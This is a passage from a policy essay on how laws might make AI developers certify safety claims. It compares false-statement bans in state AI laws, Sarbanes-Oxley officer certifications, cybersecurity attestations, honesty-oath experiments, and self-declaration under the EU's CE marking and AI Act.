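Opponents of the bill objected to the oath, among other things. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers could go to jail merely for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Another opponent wrote of jailing developers for the "thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Critics also said that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use, and a group of Caltech researchers called such confidence virtually impossible.

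Brookings replied that the bill did not require a guarantee and that the critics had misunderstood perjury. It quoted Wiener's answer to Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz: "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." This is a good answer to the fear of prison. Claiming an exemption was optional, and a developer who claimed one in good faith but was wrong could correct the error without penalty.

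Another complaint was that developers would be certifying a model before they could test it, since the model did not exist at step 1. The perjury standard answers this complaint less well. If a wrong prediction is not perjury, an oath about an untrained model commits the signer to little more than sincerity. The certificate's stated basis had more substance. A developer might have sworn, for example, that it planned to use a given amount of computing power and expected the result to be weaker than a named older model. The state could have checked the plan against the training records and the forecast against the finished model.

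Brookings also observed that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is so hard to prove. It concluded that dropping the oath might not make much difference. The low risk of conviction should reassure honest and dishonest developers alike. Brookings did report a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might use the threat of a charge against a company, and it allowed that a deliberate lie about risks of this size might deserve criminal punishment.

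### What developers must say now

Wiener's next bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), became law as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, described earlier. It requires no oath, but it forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

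In some respects this ban is stricter than perjury. It covers statements that are true but misleading, as the officer's would be if it reported the 300 failures and omitted the two successes. A statement must also be reasonable as well as made in good faith, so a developer who sincerely believed the results of a careless test could still be liable. As written, the ban would also apply outside official filings, for example to a blog post or an interview.

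The penalty is much weaker. Only the attorney general can sue, the company pays rather than the person who made the statement, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft of the bill. For a company just above the act's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The March 2024 version of Senate Bill 1047 had tied fines to the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, at up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so the first fine for a $100 million model could have reached $10 million. The 2025 act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, but the act sets no fine for them.

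New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version punished only developers who misled "knowingly", but it covered omissions as well as false statements, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, adopts California's wording, including its good-faith exception. The state no longer has to prove that the developer knew it was misleading people, which makes enforcement easier, but the law no longer explicitly mentions omissions. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

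New York also requires a disclosure statement. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. The New York Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the law that describes the statement, requires the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, but no attestation about safety. A company that fails to correct false information in the statement can owe $1,000 a day. The state opened registration in November, and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

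Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses that the Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the ban on false and misleading statements, with the same exception and fines as New York's law. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be read on the developer's premises and not copied. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

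None of the three statutes requires a developer to swear to anything about its models. The only safety document they require anyone to sign is the Illinois audit report, which the lead auditor signs. New York and Illinois let their agencies decide the form of the disclosure statement and what else it must contain, so either agency might ask for a sworn signature on it.

The Illinois audit fits the second wording well. An auditor with the logs can confirm that the company ran the tests its framework promised and reported the results accurately. The audit also covers the ban on false statements in the same section of the act, so a diligent auditor would have to compare the company's public statements with its files. In the example, that auditor might well find the engineer's 20 attempts. But the auditor would be no better able than anyone else to determine whether the model has X.

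### Trust without much verification

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the main defect of California's act is that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. The group says enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and will probably reach only egregious cases. It adds that the act sets no minimum for the commitments themselves. A company could lawfully declare that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant, as long as the declaration was true.

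The group cited New York's act as a better example because its first version required reasonable safeguards and prohibited developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The version that takes effect in January is based on disclosure, like California's act.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report the Carnegie Endowment published in November. They argue that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too soon and leave the public exposed if they wait. California, in their account, therefore lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what the companies say. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better laws. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also led the state-commissioned study that first proposed this approach, so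 the defence comes from people close to the policy.

Singer and colleagues make a reasonable case for gathering evidence first, but what the act provides falls short of verification. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, but the act gives it no power to test a model or inspect a company's files. Singer and colleagues also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and should eventually go beyond the act.

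The act's whistleblower protections are probably its best means of catching a false statement. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, and a false statement about catastrophic risk breaks it. If the company punishes such an employee, and the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The engineer who got two successes in 20 attempts could therefore report a misleading statement with some protection, if the engineer's job is covered. Developers must also keep the unredacted originals of their published documents for five years, which would help show what the company knew.

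### Whether penalties teach developers to say less

A law that punishes false statements gives companies a reason to make fewer statements. A long system card full of test results gives the attorney general hundreds of sentences to examine, far more than a two-page one. All three states also fine large developers that break their own frameworks, so a specific promise is riskier than a vague one.

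The statutes partly address this by requiring some disclosure. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but it must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why. The good-faith exception also protects a developer that reports candidly and turns out to be wrong. A summary that leaves out bad results may be misleading, which is itself an offence.

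These duties require little, however. A summary can be short, and it has to cover only the assessments the developer made under a framework it wrote itself. If that framework requires little testing, the developer has little to report. A legislature could also punish developers for omitting important facts, as New York's first version did. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have made it a violation to "omit a material fact" from a certification, though that certification concerned a developer's agreement with a federal agency.

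The objection has much less force when the regulator writes the questions. If the regulator requires the officer to list every test for X, attach the results and state what the company did not test, the officer cannot avoid the subject by drafting a vaguer sentence. The regulator can see a blank answer and draw its own conclusion. A sworn form has this advantage over a general ban on false statements, apart from the threat of prison.

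Even with a good form, a company that must report every test may limit what it discloses by running fewer of them. A cautious lawyer might have told the engineer not to try the better scaffolding at all. To prevent that, the regulator would have to prescribe a minimum set of tests, and experts have not yet agreed on what those tests should be for the most dangerous capabilities.

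## Officer certification in US law and whether signing changes conduct

The closest precedent for a sworn form with published answers comes from accounting. In the early 2000s, Enron, WorldCom and other large US companies were found to have published false accounts. In response, on 27 June 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company with more than $1.2 billion in yearly revenue to make a sworn statement about accounts the company had already filed. The order covered 947 companies.

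An officer had to either swear, in the SEC's wording, that the company's recent reports were materially truthful and complete to the best of their knowledge, or explain under oath why that statement would be incorrect. Either way, the officer had to disclose whether the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, had reviewed the statement. Officers had little room to soften the text. The SEC warned in its guidance that if an officer listed the company's reports and left one out, even by accident, the agency might class the statement as an explanation of errors.

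The SEC then published the results in a list on its website, which it updated daily from 29 July, and the Wall Street Journal ran tallies, according to Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*. This was very nearly the second response, a sworn attestation with a public record. The main difference was that the list had no note beside each name that the SEC had not checked the accounts.

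### What investors learned from the oaths

Most of the companies (688) had to certify by 14 August 2002, and more than 95% of those did. The rest were all either in bankruptcy proceedings or had accounting problems that newspapers had already reported.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, used these 688 companies to test whether the oaths told investors anything. Their method, an event study, starts by estimating how a company's shares usually move with the market. On the day of the event, the researcher calculates

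abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return),

where *a* and *b* come from the company's earlier share prices. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2, a share should rise 1.2% on a day when the market rises 1%. If it rises 2%, the abnormal return is 0.8%. One company's figure could be chance, so the researcher averages over many.

On average, share prices did not react significantly when companies certified, or on 15 August for companies that had failed to certify. Trading volume and price swings did not change significantly either. Bhattacharya and colleagues called certification a "non-event". In *FSU researcher*, Yeager (2007) reported Haslem's explanation that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

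Other researchers who studied the same summer disagreed. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found positive abnormal returns on average for companies whose officers gave sworn statements. Hirtle studied 40 bank holding companies and put their gain at 0.85% to 1%. The gains were larger at banks whose assets outsiders find hard to value, and analysts' forecasts for the certifying banks varied less over the following year. Zhang and Wiersema (2009) found higher returns where the chief executive who signed owned more of the company's shares or sat on more outside boards.

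Hirtle's result is the most interesting for AI, because a frontier developer is at least as opaque as a bank. But the sample is small, and the effect on the day of signing was significant only for banks that certified five or more days early. The Federal Reserve also spot-checked these banks' figures, so a false oath was unusually likely to be discovered, which may be partly why investors trusted the oath.

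These studies measured what investors believed about accounts that already existed, not whether the oath made anyone more honest. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was one of the companies that certified. In March 2003 the SEC alleged in a civil complaint that its founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had sworn to accounts that vastly overstated its profits.

### What officers sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

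Congress made certification permanent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002. The act requires two certificates with each periodic report. Section 302 governs the longer one, and the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) turned it into a rule. As first adopted, the rule had the chief executive and the chief financial officer each certify that:

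1. they have reviewed the report;
2. based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading;
3. based on their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition;
4. they are responsible for procedures that bring important information to their attention, and have evaluated those procedures within the past 90 days;
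5. they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in those controls;
6. the report says whether those controls have changed significantly since the evaluation.

The words "based on their knowledge" protect an officer who was honestly deceived. The fourth item makes it harder for an officer to gain that protection by not asking questions, because the officer must also vouch for the system that was supposed to inform them. An AI version would have the chief executive certify that the results of every test of a dangerous capability, including informal tests by engineers, reach the person who signs.

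The shorter certificate comes from section 906, part of the criminal law in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code. The officer states that the report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances. The certificate omits the phrase "based on my knowledge" because knowledge is part of the offence. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the officer does so "willfully", the limits are $5 million and 20 years, as FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* sets out. The section does not define the difference between knowing and willful certification.

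Chief executives of large companies cannot check the ledgers personally, so many ask division heads and controllers to sign internal statements first, and some of those managers collect statements from their own staff. These sub-certifications can alert the certifying officer to problems. If they disclose none, the officer can say in defence that nobody reported a problem. Section 302 binds only the top officers, so a division head who signs a false sub-certification does not break it, though other fraud laws may apply.

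### How often anyone enforces the certificates

Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) examined the SEC's enforcement of section 302, which covers careless officers as well as dishonest ones, in *Unflexed Muscle* and summarised their findings on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They counted fewer than two dozen SEC actions over false certification from 2020 to 2024. The agency filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 fiscal year alone. In more than twenty years, it had never brought a case based solely on an officer's negligent certification, and had apparently brought only one based solely on a knowingly false certification. Otherwise, it added the charge to fraud cases, usually against officers of small companies.

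Steinberg and Steinberg consider this deliberate neglect. The SEC does bring fraud cases against companies whose officers have certified, but it then treats the certificate as an afterthought. The figures alone could also mean that few cases arise because the certificates deter most false reports, but deterrence would not easily explain how the SEC handles the cases it does bring.

Criminal cases under section 906 are also rare. Four years after Sarbanes-Oxley passed, Madigan, in *SOX*, counted only a handful of court cases under the entire act. HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under it. Prosecutors alleged that HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion, and their case looked strong. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, and five former chief financial officers testified against him, according to PBS's *Ex HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy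 found not guilty on all 36 charges*. In June 2005, the jury acquitted him on every count after 21 days of deliberation, as CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reported.

Scrushy's acquittal is limited evidence about certification, because only one of the 36 counts concerned it. The Los Angeles Times (2005) cited experts who said that jurors who saw no fraud could hardly have convicted on that count. Lawyers in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* thought the jury had lost sight of the simple question about the certificate in a 37-page verdict form. But the certificate also added little to the prosecution's case. To prove that an officer knowingly certified false accounts, prosecutors must prove that the officer knew the accounts were false, which is already most of a fraud case. Civil courts require less proof, and in 2009 an Alabama judge held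 Scrushy liable to HealthSouth's shareholders for about $2.9 billion.

Prosecutors did better against Brian Block, the chief financial officer of a property trust called American Realty Capital Partners. In 2014 an employee told Block that the company had been miscalculating a key measure of cash flow. It had reported $0.26 a share for the first quarter, when the correct figure was $0.23. Block did not tell the auditors or the audit committee. He and two colleagues typed figures that matched nothing in the company's ledger into a spreadsheet, and he signed both certificates for the next report. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes the case in *Former Chief Financial Officer Of American Realty Capital Partners (“ARCP”) Found Guilty*. In June 2017 a jury convicted Block on all six counts, including two for false certification, and a judge later sentenced him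 to 18 months in prison.

The employee's warning and the spreadsheet proved what Block knew. Courts do not accept a signature alone as proof of knowledge. According to *SOX302 Certifications*, by the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn, two federal appeals courts have held that a section 302 certificate alone does not support a strong inference of intent to deceive.

### Separating the signature from the rest of the law

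Companies' accounts may well have become more reliable after 2002, but it is hard to tell whether officers' signatures contributed. The act that required them also created a board to oversee auditors, made managers assess their financial controls, made outside auditors check that assessment at larger companies, and protected employees who report fraud. These changes reached the same companies within a few years, so comparing accounts before and after cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

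Two comparisons help a little in separating the effect of signing from that of other requirements. The June 2002 order, issued before the act, required an oath and almost nothing else, and studies of it found either no effect on share prices or a small one. Later, smaller companies signed the same certificates as large ones but did not have to pay an auditor to check their controls. Comparing the two groups could show what the auditor adds, although small companies differ from large ones in many other ways.

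Cunningham (2025) argued in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives that officer certification and board oversight should carry more regulatory weight than audits of controls, because those audits had become expensive and procedural. The complaint about cost is fair. But judging by Steinberg and Steinberg's figures, certification looks like a weak substitute, because an officer who signs carelessly has almost nothing to fear from the SEC unless there is also a fraud case. The case for relying on certification is weaker still for AI, because financial certification rests on an annual audit by people who know how to audit accounts, and nobody yet knows how to audit an absence claim in the same way.

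### Certifying cybersecurity

Under two other US schemes, companies vouch for their security practices, which are closer to AI safety than financial accounts are. One is the cybersecurity regulation (23 NYCRR Part 500) of New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the banks, insurers and other financial firms licensed in the state. Section 500.17 requires an annual filing by 15 April. Since an amendment in November 2023, a firm must either certify that it materially complied with the regulation in the previous year, and have the records to demonstrate this, or acknowledge that it did not, name the sections it failed to meet, and give a timetable for meeting them. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign, and the firm keeps the supporting records for five years.

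Requiring both signatures combines authority with technical knowledge, and one person in a large company often doesn't have both. The second option, like the SEC's order, gives an honest firm with a problem something truthful to file. The state's RAISE Act does not require a comparable certificate from frontier AI developers.

The department has penalised firms for certificates that turned out to be wrong. In 2022 the cruise operator Carnival, which held a state licence to sell insurance, agreed to pay $5 million after several security breaches. The department found that Carnival had not fully implemented multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), so its certificates for 2018 to 2020 were improper. Later that year the vision insurer EyeMed agreed to pay $4.5 million after an intruder got into an email account that nine employees shared under a weak password. EyeMed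 had certified compliance four years in a row. The department did not need to prove in either case that an executive had lied, but it established that the certificates were wrong only after breaches had led it to investigate.

The federal scheme, which has since ended, began in September 2022, when the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose makers attested to secure development practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the common form in March 2024. The chief executive or an authorised deputy used it to confirm, among other things, that the company built its software in a secure environment and used automated tools or similar processes to look for vulnerabilities. A company that could not confirm every practice could submit a plan to fix the gaps. A knowingly false statement could be a federal crime.

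In January 2025 President Biden ordered the agency to start checking a sample of these attestations against evidence. President Trump cancelled that order's attestation provisions in June, before the checks could become routine. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the general requirement, saying that the process was unproven and burdensome and had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form if they think it useful. The process was indeed unproven, but without checks the government had little chance of finding out whether the attestations were true.

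### Experiments on signing and oaths

Psychologists have tried to measure the effect of a signature more directly. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Their most striking evidence came from 13,488 car insurance policies, on which customers who signed at the top declared about 10% more miles, which could raise their premiums. Government agencies adopted the idea.

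In 2020 the same researchers, with two others, published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. They ran five variations on the original experiments with a total of 4,559 people, and an exact repeat of one laboratory experiment with 1,235, and found that signing first made no difference. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The supposed mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, with as many people driving 40,000 miles as 10,000. The journal retracted the 2012 paper.

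The main comparison in this episode was between two places to sign, so it does not show whether signing is better than not signing. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing that in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. In their experiment, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money in a game and declared it for tax, and could keep more by under-declaring. Some took no oath, and the others took one of 21 oaths. Ten of the oaths raised honest declaration significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect. Neither experts nor members of the public identified the best oaths in advance.

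So an oath can reduce lying, if the wording is right, even when breaking it carries no legal penalty. It is unclear how far this applies to executives. The players stood to gain small sums and took the oath just before a single decision. A chief executive signs text written by lawyers, does so every quarter, and has a fortune in shares and perhaps the company's future depending on it. The threat of prosecution might make an oath affect executives more than it affected the players, but signing so routinely might reduce its effect. I know of no experiment that settles this, and executives would be hard to recruit for one.

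A larger difference is that the players knew what they had earned, but an officer who swears that a model lacks a dangerous capability may believe it and be wrong.

### What carries over to AI

A signature is informative to the extent that people with false claims refuse to sign. Suppose that 10% of absence claims are false and that every developer with a true claim signs. If half the developers with false claims refuse, the share of false claims among the signed ones is 0.05/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 5.3%, which is nearly half the regulator's original risk. If most of the false claims are honest mistakes, and 95% of the developers making them sign, the share is 0.095/0.995, or about 9.5%, which is barely below the original 10%. These numbers are invented, but accounting is probably closer to the first case and absence claims to the second.

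Accounts can also be checked later against a company's records. Anyone with the ledgers could work out that the $0.26 a share Block's company had reported should have been $0.23. An absence claim may have no such records behind it. If the developer has kept the model's weights, a court's expert can test the same model years later. Finding what the developer said was absent, using tools that existed on the day of signing, would show that the claim was false. A finding that relied on newer tools would be open to dispute, and another failure to find it would prove nothing. If the developer has deleted the weights, the test is impossible. A regulator that accepts attestations should therefore require developers to keep the weights and the full test logs for as long as it might want to prosecute. The logs could help show what the signer knew, as Block's spreadsheet did.

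Some AI safety statements are now coming under securities law, although no AI statute requires this. A company files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the SEC before selling shares to the public. In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. In July it had said that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, though it updated that threshold in August.

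Here Anthropic admits that a threshold has been met, which is the opposite of an absence claim. A company's statements against its own interest are usually easier to believe, but this one is only partly against Anthropic's interest, since investors may like to hear that progress is speeding up.

Liability for a false registration filing is stricter than for perjury. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that anyone lied, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and the officers who signed can avoid liability if they prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds for their belief. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. An officer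 who wrote "we believe the model lacks X" in an S-1 and left out the engineer's two successes could therefore be liable.

Once a company has listed its shares, its chief executive and chief financial officer must also sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates. The second item of the section 302 certificate covers the whole report, including any statement about dangerous capabilities. But these laws protect investors. The statement has to matter to someone deciding whether to buy the shares, and damages under section 11 compensate for a fall in their price. A person whom the model helped to injure could not recover under section 11 unless they also owned the stock.

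## Self-declaration under the CE mark and the EU AI Act

EU product law also relies on signatures, but it protects anyone a product might hurt, not only its maker's shareholders. The CE mark on a toy or a phone charger is the maker's own statement that the product meets EU requirements. No authority awards the mark, and many products can go on sale without outside testing.

### How a product gets its CE mark

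Suppose a company wants to sell a desk lamp in the EU.

1. The company looks up the essential requirements for lamps. EU laws state these as results, for example that normal use must not give anyone an electric shock, and leave the design to the maker.
2. It will usually follow harmonised standards, which are detailed specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. One might set the insulation a lamp needs and the voltage for testing it. Standards are voluntary, but authorities presume that a lamp built to them meets the requirements they cover.
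3. The company assesses the risks, tests the design and controls its production so that every lamp matches the design. EU law calls this procedure internal production control, or Module A.
4. It compiles a technical file containing the drawings, the risk analysis, the list of standards and the test reports, and keeps it for ten years.
5. Someone signs an EU declaration of conformity on the company's behalf. The declaration identifies the lamp and the laws it complies with, and states that the company issues it under its sole responsibility.
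6. The company puts the CE mark on the lamp and sells it.
7. National market surveillance authorities may later buy the lamp, test it and demand the file. If it is unsafe, they can order the company to fix it, withdraw it from shops or recall it from customers.

By signing the declaration, the company takes legal responsibility for the product. The declaration is not sworn, so signing one in error is not perjury. An authority that finds a defect, such as an exposed live wire, can order a recall without proving what the signer knew. This is much easier than winning a case over a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, but it depends on someone finding the defect.

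### Which products need an outside check

For riskier goods, the maker must also involve a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products. Depending on the product, the notified body may examine the design, the factory's quality system or both.

| Product | The maker may declare alone | A notified body must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mains appliances (electrical safety) | Always | Never |
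| Toys | If harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and the maker has followed them | Otherwise |
| Protective equipment | Sunglasses, gardening gloves | Respirators, climbing harnesses |
| Medical devices | Simple devices such as wheelchairs | Pacemakers, breast implants |

Legislators tend to require an outside check when a fault could kill or seriously injure someone, and sometimes when the manufacturer has no standard to follow. Both reasons would apply to a claim that an AI model cannot help with a biological weapon. But the notified body doing the check would face the same scientific obstacles as the regulator, and it would have no standard to apply.

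### How often declarations are wrong

Official inspections find many products that break the rules. In December 2017, the Commission reported that 32% of inspected toys, 40% of protective equipment and 58% of electronics did not meet EU requirements on safety or consumer information. In December 2023, the European Chemicals Agency reported that national inspectors had checked more than 2,400 consumer products for restricted chemicals and found that about 18% broke the law. The share was 52% for electrical devices, many of which had lead in their solder.

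These figures probably overstate the problem, because inspectors rightly look where they expect to find faults. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 products on a market look suspect and half of those fail, while only 2% of the other 900 do. The true failure rate is (50 + 18)/1,000, or 6.8%. Inspectors who spend 80% of their checks on the suspect group will report a failure rate of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 2%, or 40.4%, which is about six times the true rate.

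The 2017 figures also combine dangerous faults with missing information, and the protective equipment included types that a notified body must approve, so the figures are a poor measure of self-declaration alone. The testing industry's trade association has published surveys that found dangerous faults far more often in self-declared electrical goods than in independently certified ones. These surveys are more direct evidence, but the association's members sell certification and so have an interest in the result.

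The campaigns show that wrong declarations are common enough for inspectors to find many of them when they know where to look. But the campaigns depend on laboratories that can measure the lead in a cable, and an inspector who buys access to an AI model has no comparable way to measure most dangerous capabilities.

### A fraud that passed an outside check

The best-known failure of the CE mark involved a product that its maker could not self-declare. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland assessed its quality system as a notified body. In March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling them with a cheap gel made from industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its file. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.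 In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined the implants or PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that the law then in force did not generally oblige a notified body to examine devices, check business records or make unannounced visits unless it had evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Under the EU's current medical device rules, notified bodies must make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

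The case shows a limit of third-party checks, although it is sometimes cited against self-declaration. The assessor approved a file and a process, but the company sold something else. An AI developer could do the same by giving the assessor a weaker model than the one it sells, unless someone checked the model on sale against a signed fingerprint like the one Schnabl and colleagues designed.

### Self-declaration for high-risk AI

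The AI Act extends the CE system to AI products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the act as revised in July 2026. Under the act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, can also be high-risk if that product needs a third-party assessment.

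For seven of the eight listed areas, Article 43 prescribes internal control, with no notified body. Annex VI describes what the provider does:

1. It verifies that its own quality management system meets the act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

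The provider then signs a declaration of conformity under Article 47, giving the signer's name and function, and keeps it available for ten years. It affixes a CE mark, which must be digital if the system is supplied digitally. In most areas the provider must also upload a copy of the declaration to an EU database that the public can read, so a false declaration would be on public record. Providers enter critical infrastructure systems in national registers instead, and policing and migration systems in a part of the database that only authorities can see.

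The company's declaration states without qualification that the system conforms to the act, much like the wording "the model lacks X". The declaration alone would give an authority very little information, but the technical documentation behind it must include test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". An authority that doubts the company's conclusion can ask for this evidence, though the public cannot.

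Biometrics is the exception. A provider of a biometric system, such as one for face recognition, may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or any substitute specifications the Commission has issued. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. The notified body can examine the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. If all other means prove insufficient, it can also get access to the trained model, including its parameters, which outside testers of frontier models do not normally get. The Commission may extend this procedure to the other seven areas after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

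### Missing standards and later deadlines

Self-declaration works best when the maker has a detailed standard to follow, and the standards for AI are late. The act's own requirements are broad. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", and the provider must judge the remaining risk to be acceptable. Two honest providers could interpret those requirements very differently, and an authority might find it hard to prove either wrong.

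*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards and member states' delays in setting up their assessment and supervision systems as reasons for changing the timetable. The rules for the systems listed in Annex III, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on the standards being available, but the final law sets fixed dates, which will apply whether or not the standards are ready, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out.

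If the standards are not ready, a provider of biometric systems will have to go to a notified body, as a toy maker must when no standard covers its toy, but a provider of software that decides who gets a loan will still declare compliance itself, with only the act's general wording to measure against. The rule for toys seems better, because a company's own judgment is least reliable where nobody has agreed on a test. The Commission's reluctance is understandable, however, since sending every listed system to a notified body could create a long queue.

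High-risk systems that reach the market before the rules apply are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Another law firm, Cooley, says this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the rules applied can keep selling identical ones.

### Declaring a listed system not high-risk

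Article 6 of the AI Act contains the closest existing example of a regulator accepting a company's claim and recording it publicly. A provider may decide for itself that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk after all. Under Article 6(3), it can do so if the system is meant only to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
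- prepare for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do a job.

A provider that qualifies is exempt from the requirements for high-risk systems, the conformity assessment and the declaration. Nobody approves the claim beforehand, but Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and to give the document to authorities on request. Article 49(2) also requires it to register itself and the system in the EU database.

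The exemption is meant for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Regulators do not need to verify that general claim, which would be difficult. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that meets one of the four conditions may count as posing no significant risk, even though some risks might remain, without a separate assessment of its danger. The provider therefore has to defend a claim about what the system is for, which an outsider can compare with the product and its advertising. The drawback is that a system could meet a condition and still do harm.

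The public entry contains:

- the provider's name and contact details, and those of any representative;
- the system's trade name;
- its intended purpose;
- which of the four conditions the provider relies on;
- whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled.

Self-declaration under the act falls short of a sworn attestation with a public annotation because nobody takes an oath and no named officer has to sign the database entry. The entry need not state that no authority has checked the claim, so a reader who does not know the law might mistake a listing in an official EU database for approval. A short warning would be easy to add, though how people respond to such warnings is a separate question.

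For policing and migration systems, the entry goes into the restricted part of the database and omits even the condition the provider relied on to claim the exemption. An authority that wants to know why a provider considers a border-control system not high-risk has to ask for the full assessment. The outsiders most likely to notice a doubtful claim cannot see that it was made, although these systems' mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

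### The dispute over registration

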